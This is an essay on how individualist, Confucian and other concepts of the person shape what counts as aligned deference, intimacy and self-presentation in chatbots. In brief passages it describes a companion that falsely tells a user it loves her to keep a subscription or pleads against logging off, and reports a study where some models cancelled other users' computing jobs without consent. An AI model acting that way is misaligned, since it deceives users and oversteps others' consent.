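# How cultural concepts of the person shape what counts as aligned AI behaviour

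## What is a concept of the person, and what has it to do with AI behaviour?

A concept of the person is a view of what makes someone a person, what persons owe each other and what it is for a person to live well. Most people have one without ever stating it. It shows in small judgments, such as whether a grown daughter should heed her parents, or whether it is better for a colleague to speak up in a meeting or keep it friendly. Philosophers and religious teachers have worked out explicit versions, and these conflict. The individualist view holds that a person is complete before any relationship, and that reason, choice or self-awareness makes someone a person. Relational views hold that relationships partly make someone the person they are. Confucian thought, with its emphasis on roles such as child and teacher, is relational. So is Ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition often summed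 up as "a person is a person through other persons".

The conflict matters for AI because people now ask chatbots questions they might otherwise ask a friend or an aunt, and developers have to decide what makes a good reply. Researchers call an AI aligned when it behaves as people intend and would endorse. This definition doesn't specify which people, or what should happen when they want different things. One reader may find a reply respectful while another finds it cold, or thinks it encourages people to neglect their families. These readers may disagree mainly about what a person is.

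### Four meanings of personhood

Arguments about personhood quickly go wrong because the word "person" has at least four meanings. Sometimes it means a human individual, and the question is what makes up that individual, such as a body, perhaps a soul, and something that lasts from one day to the next. Sometimes calling a being a person means granting it moral status, which Molefe (2017), in *A critique of Thad Metz’s African theory of moral status*, explains in terms of direct duties. These are duties owed to the being itself, so hitting a child wrongs the child, while smashing a parked car wrongs its owner rather than the car.

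Many African philosophers also use "person" to mean someone who is morally mature, a status people reach by degrees and some never reach. A speaker can say that a selfish man of fifty is not yet a person without implying that anyone may rob him. Psychologists and anthropologists tend to study the experience of being a self, meaning the private sense of being a centre of awareness and each person's idea of where that self ends. But Spiro (1993), in *Is the Western Conception of the Self "Peculiar"?*, counted seven meanings of "self" in the literature and complained that he could never be sure which one an author meant.

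A tradition can address one of these matters in detail and leave out the others. A philosopher who holds that people earn personhood through good conduct has not yet explained what anyone owes to a baby, or to an adult with a severe mental disability. The Buddhist doctrine of *anatta*, that no permanent soul or self underlies the changing stream of experience, is about what a human individual consists of. It does not by itself settle whether a daughter may take a job her parents dislike.

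In *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, Wareham asks when, if ever, people ought to grant that an AI is a person, and notes that the little existing work on the question relies on Western conceptions. That question is about the AI's moral status. How an AI should treat the people who use it is a separate question, which developers have to answer whether or not any AI is ever a person.

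### Deference, intimacy and self-presentation

Three parts of an AI's behaviour depend heavily on the concept of the person. Deference is how far an AI yields to the wishes or judgment of a user or others, and when it objects. Intimacy is how emotionally close it invites or allows a user to become. Self-presentation is what it says or implies about what it is, what it feels and its relationship to the user. Some developers say what they want on these points in a model specification, a written statement of how they want their AI to behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its model Claude a constitution.

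An invented case shows how the three come up. A 24-year-old woman has a job offer abroad, and her parents want her to turn it down. She asks a chatbot whether to take it. She keeps using the chatbot, and months later she tells it that it understands her better than her family does and asks whether it cares about her.

It isn't obvious whom the chatbot should defer to when she asks about the job. It could serve her own preferences and help her work out what they are. It could instead give her parents' wishes some weight of their own, and then a reply that never asks why they object would be a poor one even if she likes it. If the chatbot thinks she is about to make a mistake, by going or by staying, it also has to decide whether to tell her.

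What she says months later raises questions of both intimacy and self-presentation. If the chatbot accepts the compliment, it may draw her further from her family, but if it brushes the compliment aside, it may hurt someone with few other people to talk to. Her question about caring has no neutral answer, because "yes", "no" and "I am only a program" all imply something about what the chatbot is.

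The case leaves out where she lives, what faith she grew up in and whether her parents depend on her income. Psychologists have been arguing for 35 years about whether a person's country is a good basis for filling such gaps, for example by assuming that family will count for more if she writes from Osaka than if she writes from Ohio.

### Independent and interdependent selves

*Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991) proposed that people see themselves in two broadly different ways. Someone with an independent self sees their behaviour as coming mainly from their own thoughts, feelings and abilities, and tries to discover and express what makes them unique. Someone with an interdependent self sees themselves as part of a relationship, and bases their behaviour on what they believe the others in it think and feel. One of the paper's examples is a child who will not eat supper. American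 parents tell the child to think of starving children in Ethiopia and be glad to be different from them. Japanese parents mention the farmer who worked hard to grow the rice and will feel bad if it goes to waste.

Both selves are less extreme than their labels suggest. Independent people respond to others, but Markus and Kitayama think they do so largely to find the best way of expressing themselves, or to have their view of themselves confirmed. Interdependent people have their own opinions and talents, but learn to keep them in check for the sake of the relationship. In cultures that prize interdependence, maturity means exercising this control voluntarily. So if the woman of 24 holds back her own wish to go, an adviser might see her as giving in, or as doing what she considers mature.

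The two psychologists placed the independent self in much of American culture and in many Western European cultures, and the interdependent self in Japan and elsewhere in Asia, as well as in Africa, Latin America and much of southern Europe. They cautioned that these were general tendencies, that the American pattern might fit white middle-class men best, and that some views of the self might fit neither type. Later researchers repeated these caveats less often than the contrast itself, which became a standard tool. Ge and colleagues have since used the contrast in a survey of how much control people want over AI.

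### Why "the West against the rest" fails

In an early critique, *Culture and self* (1999), Matsumoto reviewed the studies that Markus and Kitayama had cited, along with literature from three other sources, and concluded that the evidence "severely challenges" their theory as an explanation of national differences. Questionnaires that compared Americans with East Asians repeatedly failed to find the expected gap.

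In *Beyond the ‘East–West’ Dichotomy*, Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016) suspected that a tendency to agree with survey statements was distorting the usual measures of independence and interdependence. Those questionnaires scored the two separately, and nearly all their statements were worded so that agreeing raised the score. People who tend to agree could therefore score high on both, and this tendency is stronger in some populations than in others. The team wrote statements for both ends of each scale and corrected for the tendency. They first gave 62 statements to 2,924 students in 16 nations and found seven dimensions in the answers, each contrasting a way of being independent with a way of being interdependent. They then tested a revised questionnaire on 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations.

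The table shows average scores on the seven dimensions for three of the six world regions in the adult study. Scores are in standard deviations from the mean of the six regions, and positive scores are toward the independent end. Scores between about −0.6 and 0.6 are too uncertain to rely on.

| Domain | Independent end | Interdependent end | Western | Southern and Eastern Asian | Sub-Saharan African |
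| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defining the self | Difference | Similarity | 0.85 | −0.64 | −1.21 |
| Experiencing the self | Self-containment | Connection to others | 0.53 | −0.19 | 1.22 |
| Making decisions | Self-direction | Receptiveness to influence | 0.77 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Looking after oneself | Self-reliance | Dependence on others | −0.32 | −0.66 | −1.43 |
| Moving between contexts | Consistency | Variability | −0.22 | −0.79 | −0.41 |
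| Communicating | Self-expression | Harmony | 0.82 | −0.82 | −0.45 |
| Conflicting interests | Self-interest | Commitment to others | −1.01 | −0.42 | 1.64 |

The Western samples were not independent on every dimension, nor were the other regions' samples interdependent on every one. The Western samples leaned towards independence on difference, self-direction and self-expression, but were also the most committed to others of any region. The sub-Saharan African samples combined similarity to others and dependence on them with the highest self-interest and self-containment of any region. Among the regions not shown in the table, the Middle Eastern samples reported both the strongest connection to others and the strongest self-reliance, and the Latin American samples scored at least as independent as the Western ones on six of the seven dimensions.

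The results also count against a weaker version of the old idea, in which cultures are independent in different ways but still line up overall from more independent to less. If that were true, the seven averages should rise and fall together from one group to the next, but Vignoles and colleagues found that almost half of the correlations between them were negative. Samples also differ within regions. Both Japanese samples were among the highest of all on self-direction and self-containment, unlike the other Asian samples, which fits poorly with a theory that took Japan as its model of interdependence.

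The regional profiles deserve some caution because they come from convenience samples. The only Americans in the Western group were 92 people from Colorado. Five of the seven sub-Saharan groups answered in English, and two of those consisted of teachers. The team also dropped nine samples after finding duplicated data. I would not rely much on the exact African or Western scores. The negative result is more reliable because it requires only that scores on the different dimensions don't rise and fall together, and that pattern appears throughout the data.

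Kitayama has since stopped treating interdependence as one thing, though he still separates the West from other regions. *Varieties of Interdependence and the Emergence of the Modern West* (2022), by Kitayama, Salvador and colleagues, reviews newer research and describes four forms of interdependence in four regions. On this account, East Asians protect relationships by avoiding conflict and playing themselves down. People in Arab societies assert themselves to show strength on behalf of family or tribe. Latin Americans express emotion freely, especially warm emotions that bring people closer, and South Asians argue to settle differences. The scheme omits Sub-Saharan Africa, and Kitayama and his colleagues acknowledge that full evidence on the South Asian form is still lacking.

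They defend the distinction by arguing that similar behaviour can serve different ends. In one experiment they cite, participants listed either their differences from family and friends or their similarities to them. Westerners then rated themselves more flatteringly after thinking about differences, and Arabs after thinking about similarities, perhaps because they saw a strong self as something to offer the group. This is good evidence that boasting doesn't mean the same thing everywhere, but weaker evidence that everyone outside the West shares an underlying interdependence.

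This dispute stems from a disagreement about method. Kitayama and colleagues trust experimental tasks more than questionnaires because people have poor access to their own habits. Vignoles and colleagues reply that a theory cannot be refuted if every failed prediction is blamed on measurement. Both have a point, but Kitayama and colleagues oddly rely in part on national collectivism scores, which also come from questionnaires, to argue that Latin Americans are not really independent.

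The common ground between the two camps may matter more for an AI, because two people can both be deeply interdependent and want opposite things from an adviser. Advice to keep the peace at home might suit the 24-year-old woman if her family avoids conflict, but baffle her if her relatives look after one another by arguing.

### Texts, averages and individuals

Claims about culture and AI draw on philosophical texts, national averages and the beliefs of particular people, and these are easily confused. Spiro went to Burma to find out what kind of people believe the doctrine of *anatta*, the scriptural teaching that there is no soul, and how it shapes their economic and political life. After a few months he had to change his plans, because the villagers he lived with firmly believed in a soul. They felt that they had one. They also hoped for a better rebirth, and saw no point in earning merit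 if somebody else would enjoy the reward.

Even scholars of a single tradition can disagree about what its concept of the person is. *Akan Philosophy of the Person* describes how Kwasi Wiredu and Kwame Gyekye, two philosophers from the Akan people of West Africa, give very different accounts of their people's concept. They disagree about how much personhood depends on social recognition and how much on what a human being is born with.

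Average survey scores cannot replace a reading of a tradition's texts. High self-interest scores from African samples do not refute Ubuntu, because Ubuntu is a view of how people should live, and people often commend what they find hard to do. Vignoles and colleagues interpret the scores as a sign of people coping with difficult living conditions.

The inference a chatbot is most likely to make is from a group's average to an individual, and the survey of 55 groups shows that this can be badly wrong. Across the groups, self-reliance had a correlation of −0.89 with self-containment, the opposite of connection to others, so people in more self-reliant groups tended to be more connected on average. Among individuals within the groups, the correlation was only −0.08. Someone who knew that the woman of 24 came from a self-reliant culture could reasonably guess that her compatriots, on average,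 feel close to their families, but knowing that she herself is self-reliant would barely help them guess whether she feels close to hers. The same limit applies to her parents, who may also disagree with each other about the job.

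## What does an individualist view of the person ask of an AI?

The best-known sources of the individualist view are John Locke in the 1690s, Immanuel Kant in the 1780s and John Stuart Mill in the 1850s. They disagreed about what matters in a person. For Locke it was self-awareness, for Kant the capacity to give oneself a moral law, and for Mill choosing one's own way of life, so an AI could satisfy one of them and fail another.

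### Locke, Kant and Mill on the person

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, separates a "man" from a "person". A man is a living body of a certain shape, so a human with no more reason than a cat is still a man, and a parrot that could philosophise would still be a parrot. A person is a thinking being that has reason and "can consider itself as itself" at different times and places. Consciousness makes someone the same person over time. Her past actions are hers if she is conscious of them as her own, and this makes it just to reward or punish her for them. Locke therefore argues that punishing Socrates awake for what only Socrates asleep had thought would be like punishing a man for what his twin did.

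This definition is called individualist mainly because it does not mention other people. It is a theory of what makes someone the same person over time and answerable for her acts. It does not cover how to live or how to treat an adult who is about to make a mistake, so no rule for chatbots follows from it alone. Some critics, such as Mhlambi, who draws on Ubuntu, also reject rationality as the mark of a person.

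In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant supplies rules for how to treat rational beings. They are ends in themselves, and nobody may use them merely as means. Their dignity rests on autonomy, which for Kant means acting only on principles that one could at the same time will as law for every rational being. The word now often means doing what one prefers, but someone who just follows her inclinations is not autonomous in Kant's sense, because what she wants determines the principle she acts on. Kant also holds that a human being's absolute worth doesn't depend on external relations. Yet his moral ideal is social, a "realm of ends" in which each member makes laws for all and is also bound by them.

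Mill's account in *On Liberty* (1859) is closest to what people now mean by autonomy. He writes that someone who lets others choose her plan of life needs only an ape-like talent for imitation, while someone who chooses for herself has to observe, reason, decide and stick to the decision. He holds that she is sovereign in whatever concerns only herself. Mill bases this on utility and expressly declines to appeal to abstract right. For him, liberty matters because of what it does for people over a lifetime, which Kant would think far too weak a foundation.

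Mill and Kant also disagree about a gifted man who decides to drift through life. Mill would let others tell him he is a fool, but would not let them stop him. Kant thinks the man is failing in a duty to himself, since he owes it to the humanity in his own person to develop his abilities.

Mill excluded children from his principle, and also what he called "backward states of society", where he thought despotism legitimate if it aimed at improvement. A developer who extends the principle to adult users everywhere has good reason to drop the second exclusion, but can't present the result as Mill's own view.

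### Deference: warn, advise, leave the decision

Mill's principle forbids compulsion, whether by legal penalties or by the pressure of public opinion, when the only aim is the person's own good. A chatbot rarely compels anyone, but it can leave out an option it disapproves of, refuse to help with a lawful plan, or repeat its objections until the user gives up. A norm against paternalism in AI therefore covers more than the principle does. It relies on Mill's reasons for the principle, which are that people usually know their own circumstances best and that they develop by choosing.

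An AI can act on those reasons without being agreeable. Mill allows people to press advice and exhortation on someone who hasn't asked for it, provided that person remains the final judge. He also wished people would point out each other's faults more freely than politeness allowed. By his standard, an AI therefore does badly if it praises a hopeless business plan or refuses to discuss it. The standard is the same for a friend and a paid adviser, whereas some proposals derive an AI's duties from the human role it fills.

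Mill uses the example of an unsafe bridge to show when a bystander may intervene. If a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If there is only a danger that he will fall, the bystander may warn him but not stop him, since only the man himself can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for a child, for someone delirious, and for anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. The last exception is hard for a chatbot to apply because it has only the user's words to go on, and an eager developer could stretch "too absorbed to reflect" to cover everyone who is in love or angry.

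Kant reaches a similar norm from different premises, but he asks for more active help. Respecting people as ends includes adopting their goals as one's own, as far as possible, so an assistant modelled on Kant would help with a user's projects as well as avoid interfering with them. It would not help her deceive a third party, even if she wanted it to. It would not assume that her current wishes settle what she ought to do, but it also could not do her moral reasoning for her, because she must give herself the moral law rather than take it from somebody else.

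### Intimacy: independent judgment and chosen attachments

The case for an AI keeping some distance from its users starts from Mill's claim that judgment, like a muscle, improves only with use. Mill still thought other people's customs deserved some deference, as evidence of what experience had taught them. But their experience may have been narrow, they may have misread it, or it may not suit the person deciding. A user can likewise treat an AI's advice as evidence to weigh. If she becomes so attached to the AI that she stops weighing its advice, she loses practice at judging. On this reasoning, an AI should avoid the kind of closeness that makes disagreeing with it feel like a betrayal.

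This derivation is loose, because the argument is about judgment and intimacy is mostly about feeling. Many people love a friend but ignore the friend's advice. The same chapter of Mill also provides a good defence of AI companionship. He wanted "different experiments of living", in which people could test unusual ways of life at their own risk, and he thought his own society was far too hostile to eccentricity. An adult who knows what a chatbot is and prefers its company in the evenings is conducting such an experiment, and disapproval from her neighbours or the chatbot's developer is no reason to stop her.

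Mill would not enforce a contract in which someone sold himself into slavery, because that person would be using his freedom to give it up. He thought this reasoning applied well beyond slavery, and an opponent of AI companions might appeal to it. But users, unlike slaves, can normally leave, so the comparison becomes serious only where a product is built to make leaving hard, for instance if a companion pleads with the user each time she tries to log off.

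The stronger individualist argument for limits concerns who profits. Mill was unsure whether society should tolerate people who make a living by encouraging harmful habits, such as keepers of gambling houses. He saw force in the argument that people should make their own choices, wise or not, without being manipulated by those who profit from stirring up their inclinations, but he would not say whether it justified punishment. He was more definite that alcohol sellers' interest in promoting excess was "a real evil" and justified restrictions. A company that earns more when lonely people use its AI for longer has the same kind of interest. This supports a narrower norm than emotional distance, under which the AI may accept an attachment the user has formed but should not cultivate one for its developer's benefit.

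### Self-presentation: what she needs to know to choose

Truthfulness has firmer support. Kant considers a man who makes a promise he intends to break. The man uses the person he deceives merely as a means, because she cannot share a purpose that depends on her not knowing it. A chatbot that tells a user it loves her so that she will renew her subscription closely fits this pattern. Its developer can be blamed for the deception, whether or not the chatbot can.

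Mill argues that requiring a warning label on poisons does not infringe the buyer's liberty, because the buyer cannot wish not to know that the product is dangerous. By analogy, a user needs to know that she is talking to an AI, roughly what it can and cannot do, and who profits from the conversation. If she is deciding how much of her life to build around it, she also needs an honest answer about whether it has feelings, including how uncertain that answer is.

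The analogy weakens once she knows these things. People sometimes wish not to be reminded, as when they read novels, and a user may knowingly set up a romantic role-play. Mill asked for consent that is "free, voluntary, and undeceived", which doesn't require a disclaimer in every message. Kant's test doesn't require one either, since she shares the purpose of a fiction she has asked for. Under both standards, the AI must drop the fiction when she sincerely asks whether it is true.

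### Has AI development already adopted this view?

Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues in *Culture in the Code* that AI developers have adopted an individualist view of the person without noticing. She objects that AI systems treat a person as a bounded, autonomous self and a community as a collection of such selves. She also objects that they treat values as preferences that developers can infer from behaviour, express as numbers and then optimise.

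Schmer-Galunder's main evidence for the first part is ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled images that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012. She relies on an analysis by Kate Crawford, who found 2,833 subcategories under "person". The labels on a photograph of a woman smiling in a bikini included "slut", and a young man drinking beer was labelled an "alcoholic". Schmer-Galunder argues that this reduces people to isolated attributes and cuts them off from their relationships. She adds that software turns a name that ties someone to her ancestors into a unique identifier, and a funeral into a type of event.

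These examples show that the people who built ImageNet let crude moral judgments into it, but are poor evidence of a theory of the person. "Slut" is a community's judgment on a woman for breaking its rules, which hardly treats her as autonomous. ImageNet was also made for recognising what is in pictures, and image recognition systems don't advise anyone about their parents. Schmer-Galunder writes that relational ideas of the person are absent from AI datasets, but today's chatbots learn from enormous amounts of text, including novels, family advice columns and books on Ubuntu and Confucius. We can't tell from ImageNet whether those ideas affect how a chatbot behaves.

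The second part is more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained to score well with that model. This does turn value judgments into numbers to be maximised. Schmer-Galunder objects that some goods have no common scale (a treasured friend can't be replaced by another who performs the same function), that the meaning of an act depends on the relationships around it, and that values change while the training target stays fixed.

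*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the related argument that duties within a relationship are not preferences, because they build up over the course of the relationship. It also argues that scoring one output at a time during training can miss harm that accumulates. This is a weakness when a user grows attached over months and no single reply is at fault. Raters might catch some of this harm if they judged long histories, so part of the problem may be what they are shown, not the use of preferences itself.

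Still, using preference scores does not determine what people prefer. Raters can reward a reply for asking how a decision will affect the user's family. Not all alignment research works with bare preferences, either. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), for example, includes "thick models of value" in its subtitle. The claim holds for one influential training method but is too broad as a description of the field.

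It is also unfair to the individualists. Kant distinguishes things with a price, which can be replaced by an equivalent, from persons, whose dignity has no equivalent. This is close to Schmer-Galunder's own point about the friend. Mill took a person's free choice as evidence of what is good for her, but he scorned the idea that adding up likings could settle how people should behave, since a preference that many share is "still only many people's liking instead of one".

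Western thought also contains relational accounts of the person. Feminist philosophers of relational autonomy keep self-government as an ideal but deny that anyone achieves it alone. Children learn to trust their own judgment from people who take it seriously, and an adult can lose that trust if her partner belittles her. Some see relationships as causes of autonomy, while others count certain social conditions, such as not being under someone else's control, as part of autonomy itself. An AI guided by these views would consider whether the people around a user, and the AI itself, strengthen her ability to make up her own mind.

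Catholic personalists such as Jacques Maritain and Karol Wojtyła (later Pope John Paul II) hold that every person has a dignity that no collective may override, and that people fulfil themselves by giving themselves to others. A personalist could accept most of the norms on deference and truthfulness but still worry about an AI companion that never needs anything from the user.

Schmer-Galunder doesn't deny any of this, and she couldn't do so consistently. She says that a relational view leaves room for autonomy, and she builds her case partly on two European thinkers, Marcel Mauss and Ludwig Wittgenstein. The reply therefore shows that "Western" can't be equated with "bounded individual", but it doesn't settle whether engineers have drawn only on the thinnest part of the Western tradition.

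### When everyone has their own agent

If a community were only a collection of individuals, giving each one a loyal AI might seem enough to serve the whole. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when such agents have to share something. They ran up to five recent models through 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for merging code before a deadline, urgent patients seeking slots at a full clinic, and groups placing a joint food order or booking. In one arrangement, a single coordinator agent served everyone. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another.

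The table gives average scores for two of the models. The measures differ between settings, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

| Setting | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
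| Code queue | Value of merged code, as share of the best feasible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Group orders and bookings | One user's particular request honoured | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Selfishness explains little of this. In the computing setting, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request but often hadn't read it before ordering. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the orders met the request, compared with 46% in reruns without the block. At the clinic, better instructions raised the results of separate Opus 5 agents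 from 71% to 95%, higher than the coordinator's.

The experiment matters for the individualist view because it shows that serving each user faithfully but separately can leave users worse off, including the one whose modest request for a side dish gets lost. It does not test culture, since no scenario varied the users' backgrounds or ideas of the person. The coordinator had everyone's requests in one place but no relational outlook. The fixes kept one agent per user, so a remedy does not have to make the AI less individualist.

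Some models cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without asking, and the group usually scored higher in runs where this happened. Opus 5 never did it. Another Claude model judged whether the users had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. The finding gives individualists, and anyone else who thinks people may not be used merely as means, a reason to prefer that a model not touch others' jobs without consent, even if the group scores lower.

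### The job offer and the question about caring

The 24-year-old woman with the job offer is an adult, and where she works is largely her own concern. An AI following Mill would help her find out what she wants and what the job is really like. If it thought she was making a mistake, it would say so, explain why, and leave the decision to her, even if her parents disapproved.

Even on the most individualist of these views, the chatbot should still ask why her parents object. Mill holds people to definite obligations, and he thinks that someone who has encouraged others to build plans on her conduct takes on duties towards them. If her parents live on her income, or bought a house near hers because she said she would stay, the choice no longer concerns only her. He also blames people who disregard the feelings of those close to them, unless a more pressing duty or a reasonable preference for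 their own interests justifies it.

It would not treat her parents' wishes as binding just because they are her parents. When Mill attacked fathers who left young children uneducated, he mocked the idea that a man's children were literally a part of himself. A relational view of the family takes something like that idea seriously. Mill could still respect a daughter's choice to stay at home. He preferred following custom intelligently to following it blindly, and she would not be imitating anybody if she had thought it over and wanted to live near her parents.

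Months later, when she says that the chatbot understands her better than her family does, it could point out that it has heard only her side and ask whether she has been leaving decisions to it. If she asks whether it cares about her, it should tell her what it is and what nobody yet knows about it, even if a "yes" would comfort her more. Kant rules out comforting lies whatever good they might do, and Mill lists falsehood among the wrongs people do to others. If she understands all this and still wants to talk to the chatbot every evening, neither Kant nor Mill gives it grounds to push her away.

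## What does a Confucian view of the person ask of an AI?

A Confucian adviser would begin from the fact that the 24-year-old woman is her parents' daughter, whereas Mill would ask first what she wants and then what she owes them. Confucius (551–479 BCE) was a teacher and official in one of the rival states of ancient China. His followers collected his sayings in the *Analects*, and Mencius, the best known of his early successors, developed his ideas in the fourth century BCE. How their ideas apply to an AI depends on how one reads them and on what place an AI could take among a person's relationships.

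### Role ethics

The American philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont call the ethics of the *Analects* a role ethics, in which duties come from roles such as child, teacher or friend. They define a person as "the totality of roles" she lives in relation to particular other people. *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2020) adopts this definition for its work on robots. On this definition, a woman who is a daughter, a colleague and a friend has no separate self that plays these roles. A role also sets a standard for the relationship it describes, since anyone who calls a woman a daughter has some idea of what a good daughter does.

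Confucians traditionally name five central relationships: parent and child, ruler and minister, husband and wife, older and younger sibling, and friend and friend. All but the last are unequal. People first learn to care for others within the family and should then extend that care outwards, though they owe strangers less than they owe their parents.

The chief Confucian virtue is *ren*, or humaneness, which nobody acquires alone. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019), in *Confucian Robot Ethics*, give the example of a father who learns to be a good father from dealing with his daughter, not from books. People express humaneness through *li*, or ritual propriety, which covers everything from mourning to everyday greetings. Humaneness and ritual depend on each other. In *Analects* 3.3 Confucius asks what use ritual is to someone who isn't humane, and in 12.1 he describes humaneness as restraining oneself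 and returning to ritual.

A person's conduct should also fit the name of their role. Confucius says in *Analects* 13.3 that his first act in government would be to rectify names, and in 12.11 that a ruler should be a ruler and a son a son. A father must behave as the word "father" implies, and people shouldn't call a man a father if he isn't one. Living up to these names takes a lifetime of self-cultivation, in which people watch how others behave, reflect on their own conduct and try again.

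### Roles or character?

Other scholars read Confucius as a virtue ethicist, closer to Aristotle. On their reading, good character comes first, and people develop and show it in their roles. *Robots as Moral Advisors*, by Kim, Wen and colleagues, treats role ethics as a kind of virtue ethics, distinctive in that a person might cultivate some of Aristotle's virtues in seclusion but can become a good daughter only with her parents.

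The dispute matters because it affects what a person can judge her roles by. Mencius argues in 2A6 that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and not from any wish to please the child's parents. He thinks this response and a sense of shame are among the "sprouts" in every human being from which virtue can grow. That supports the virtue reading, because people have the sprouts before any particular role has trained them. A woman who has them can notice when her family asks something wrong of her. A role ethicist has to base that criticism on the woman's other roles, or on what the role of daughter is for.

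Designers face a similar choice. If they follow role ethics, they first have to decide what role the AI has and towards whom, which is hard when the same chatbot helps with homework in one conversation and heartbreak in another. If they follow the virtue reading, they would want the same honesty and care in both conversations, but they would have less guidance about how the AI should act differently in each.

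### Respect and remonstrance

Confucian deference leaves room for objection, though people often mistake it for obedience. In *Analects* 4.18 Confucius says that a child may gently remonstrate with parents, objecting respectfully when they are going wrong. If they won't listen, the child remains reverent, doesn't defy them, and carries on without resentment. In 14.22 he is blunter, advising a disciple who asks about serving a ruler to stand up to him without deceiving him. In 12.23 he tells a disciple to advise friends loyally and tactfully, and to stop if they will not listen.

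According to the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a short dialogue probably from the third century BCE, a son who simply obeys his father fails him. In chapter 15, the disciple Zengzi asks whether a son who obeys his father's every order is filial. Confucius is appalled by the question. He replies that when a father is about to do wrong, his son must argue with him to keep him from doing it, as a minister must with a ruler.

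These passages allow different responses when an objection fails. A great minister resigns when he can no longer serve his ruler in the right way, according to *Analects* 11.24, but a child can't resign. Mencius warns in 4B30 that fathers and sons should not press each other to be good, because this is what friends do and it damages the affection between parent and child. How an AI should object therefore depends a good deal on whether it resembles a child, a minister or a friend.

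### Robots that rebuke their users

Zhu and his co-authors chose the friend. They began from experiments some of them had run, in which participants read about or watched a person ordering a robot to destroy "the computer" in a room with two computers. The robot asked which one. Afterwards, participants were more likely to believe that the robot considered the act permissible, and they considered it more permissible themselves. A robot can apparently weaken a moral norm just by asking for clarification, without anyone intending it.

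Zhu and colleagues conclude that a robot should be willing to rebuke its user, even at some cost to politeness. They cite *Analects* 1.3, where Confucius says that clever talk and a fine appearance are rarely signs of goodness, as a warning against an AI that always pleases. The robot should speak up when it hears the request, before the user acts, because Confucius sees no point in censuring what is already past. It should blame someone only if blame is likely to make her reflect. Mencius considered the "heart of shame" the sprout of righteousness, and Zhu and colleagues hope that rebukes from a trusted companion will nurture it until she questions her own conduct unprompted. They also allow for gentler responses, since a polite hint may work better on someone who already reflects a lot.

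A chatbot that takes instructions looks more like a Confucian minister than a Confucian friend, which limits what it should comment on. A minister should be candid with the ruler about the matter at hand and can refuse to take part in wrongdoing. A friend takes an interest in the other's whole character. An AI modelled on the friend would therefore have reason to remark on how a user speaks about her sister when she only wanted help with an email, and many users would find this intrusive.

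The philosopher JeeLoo Liu has proposed three principles for Confucian robots. First, a robot must fulfil its assigned role. Second, when it has other options, it must not impose on people what they would least want. Third, it must help people improve morally where the first two principles allow, and refuse to help with projects that would bring out their evil qualities. In *The Confucian Matador*, Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020) doubt that engineers could usefully program such rules into a robot, but think the rules could be used to judge a finished design. The order of the principles is a weakness, because whoever assigns the role controls the robot's highest duty. If a company gives an AI companion the role of keeping users talking, Liu's first principle favours the company. A Confucian could respond by rectifying the name, arguing that something built to keep a lonely person talking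 should not be called a companion.

### Does role-based language change what people do?

Researchers from this group have tested whether a robot that mentions roles influences people more than one that cites rules. Kim and colleagues asked 199 American adults to roll a virtual die in private and report the result. A five earned the largest bonus, 90 cents, and a six earned nothing, so participants could gain by lying. Before they rolled, a small humanoid robot on video told some of them that cheating is wrong, others that cheating would make them cheaters, and others that a good member of their community of online workers would not cheat at other workers' expense. A control group heard no moral advice.

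If everyone had reported honestly, about 17% of the reports would have been fives. The share was 35% in the control group, 38% in the group that heard the rule, 48% in the "cheater" group and 43% in the role group. None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. Participants with more collectivist attitudes did not respond better to the role-based advice, although the researchers had expected them to.

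In *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication...*, Wen, Kim and colleagues ran four experiments with 316 American adults in total. Participants counted every "a", "an" and "the" in two passages from an 1847 book about trades. Between the passages, a robot reminded some participants that accepting payment obliged them to provide good data, and reminded others that a good paid participant helps researchers by providing good data. The rest received only thanks.

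Wen and colleagues had predicted that the obligation would work better in such a short encounter. In one experiment, accuracy improved most after the role-based reminder. The data were about 18 times as likely if this reminder and a simple thank-you had different effects as if they had the same effect. In another experiment, the role-based reminder improved people's attitudes to careful work. These were the only two effects in 16 analyses of accuracy, time, attitudes, perceived norms and intentions, and the researchers acknowledge that some findings could be false positives. They suggest that role-based language works when people can reflect or practise straight afterwards. This explanation fits the Confucian account of self-cultivation, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

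Neither study tests Confucian ethics well. "Paid research participant" is a thin role compared with "daughter", and the participants had known the robot for only a few minutes, through a screen. A Confucian would expect a rebuke to work because of a long relationship, which no participant had with the robot.

A related experiment supports a more modest point about candour. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues asked people how a robot should refuse an order that was both wrong and hard for it to carry out, such as throwing hot coffee at someone. Their results suggest that the robot should always give the moral reason, whether or not it also mentions the difficulty. A chatbot that says it "can't" help when it means it shouldn't is avoiding remonstrance.

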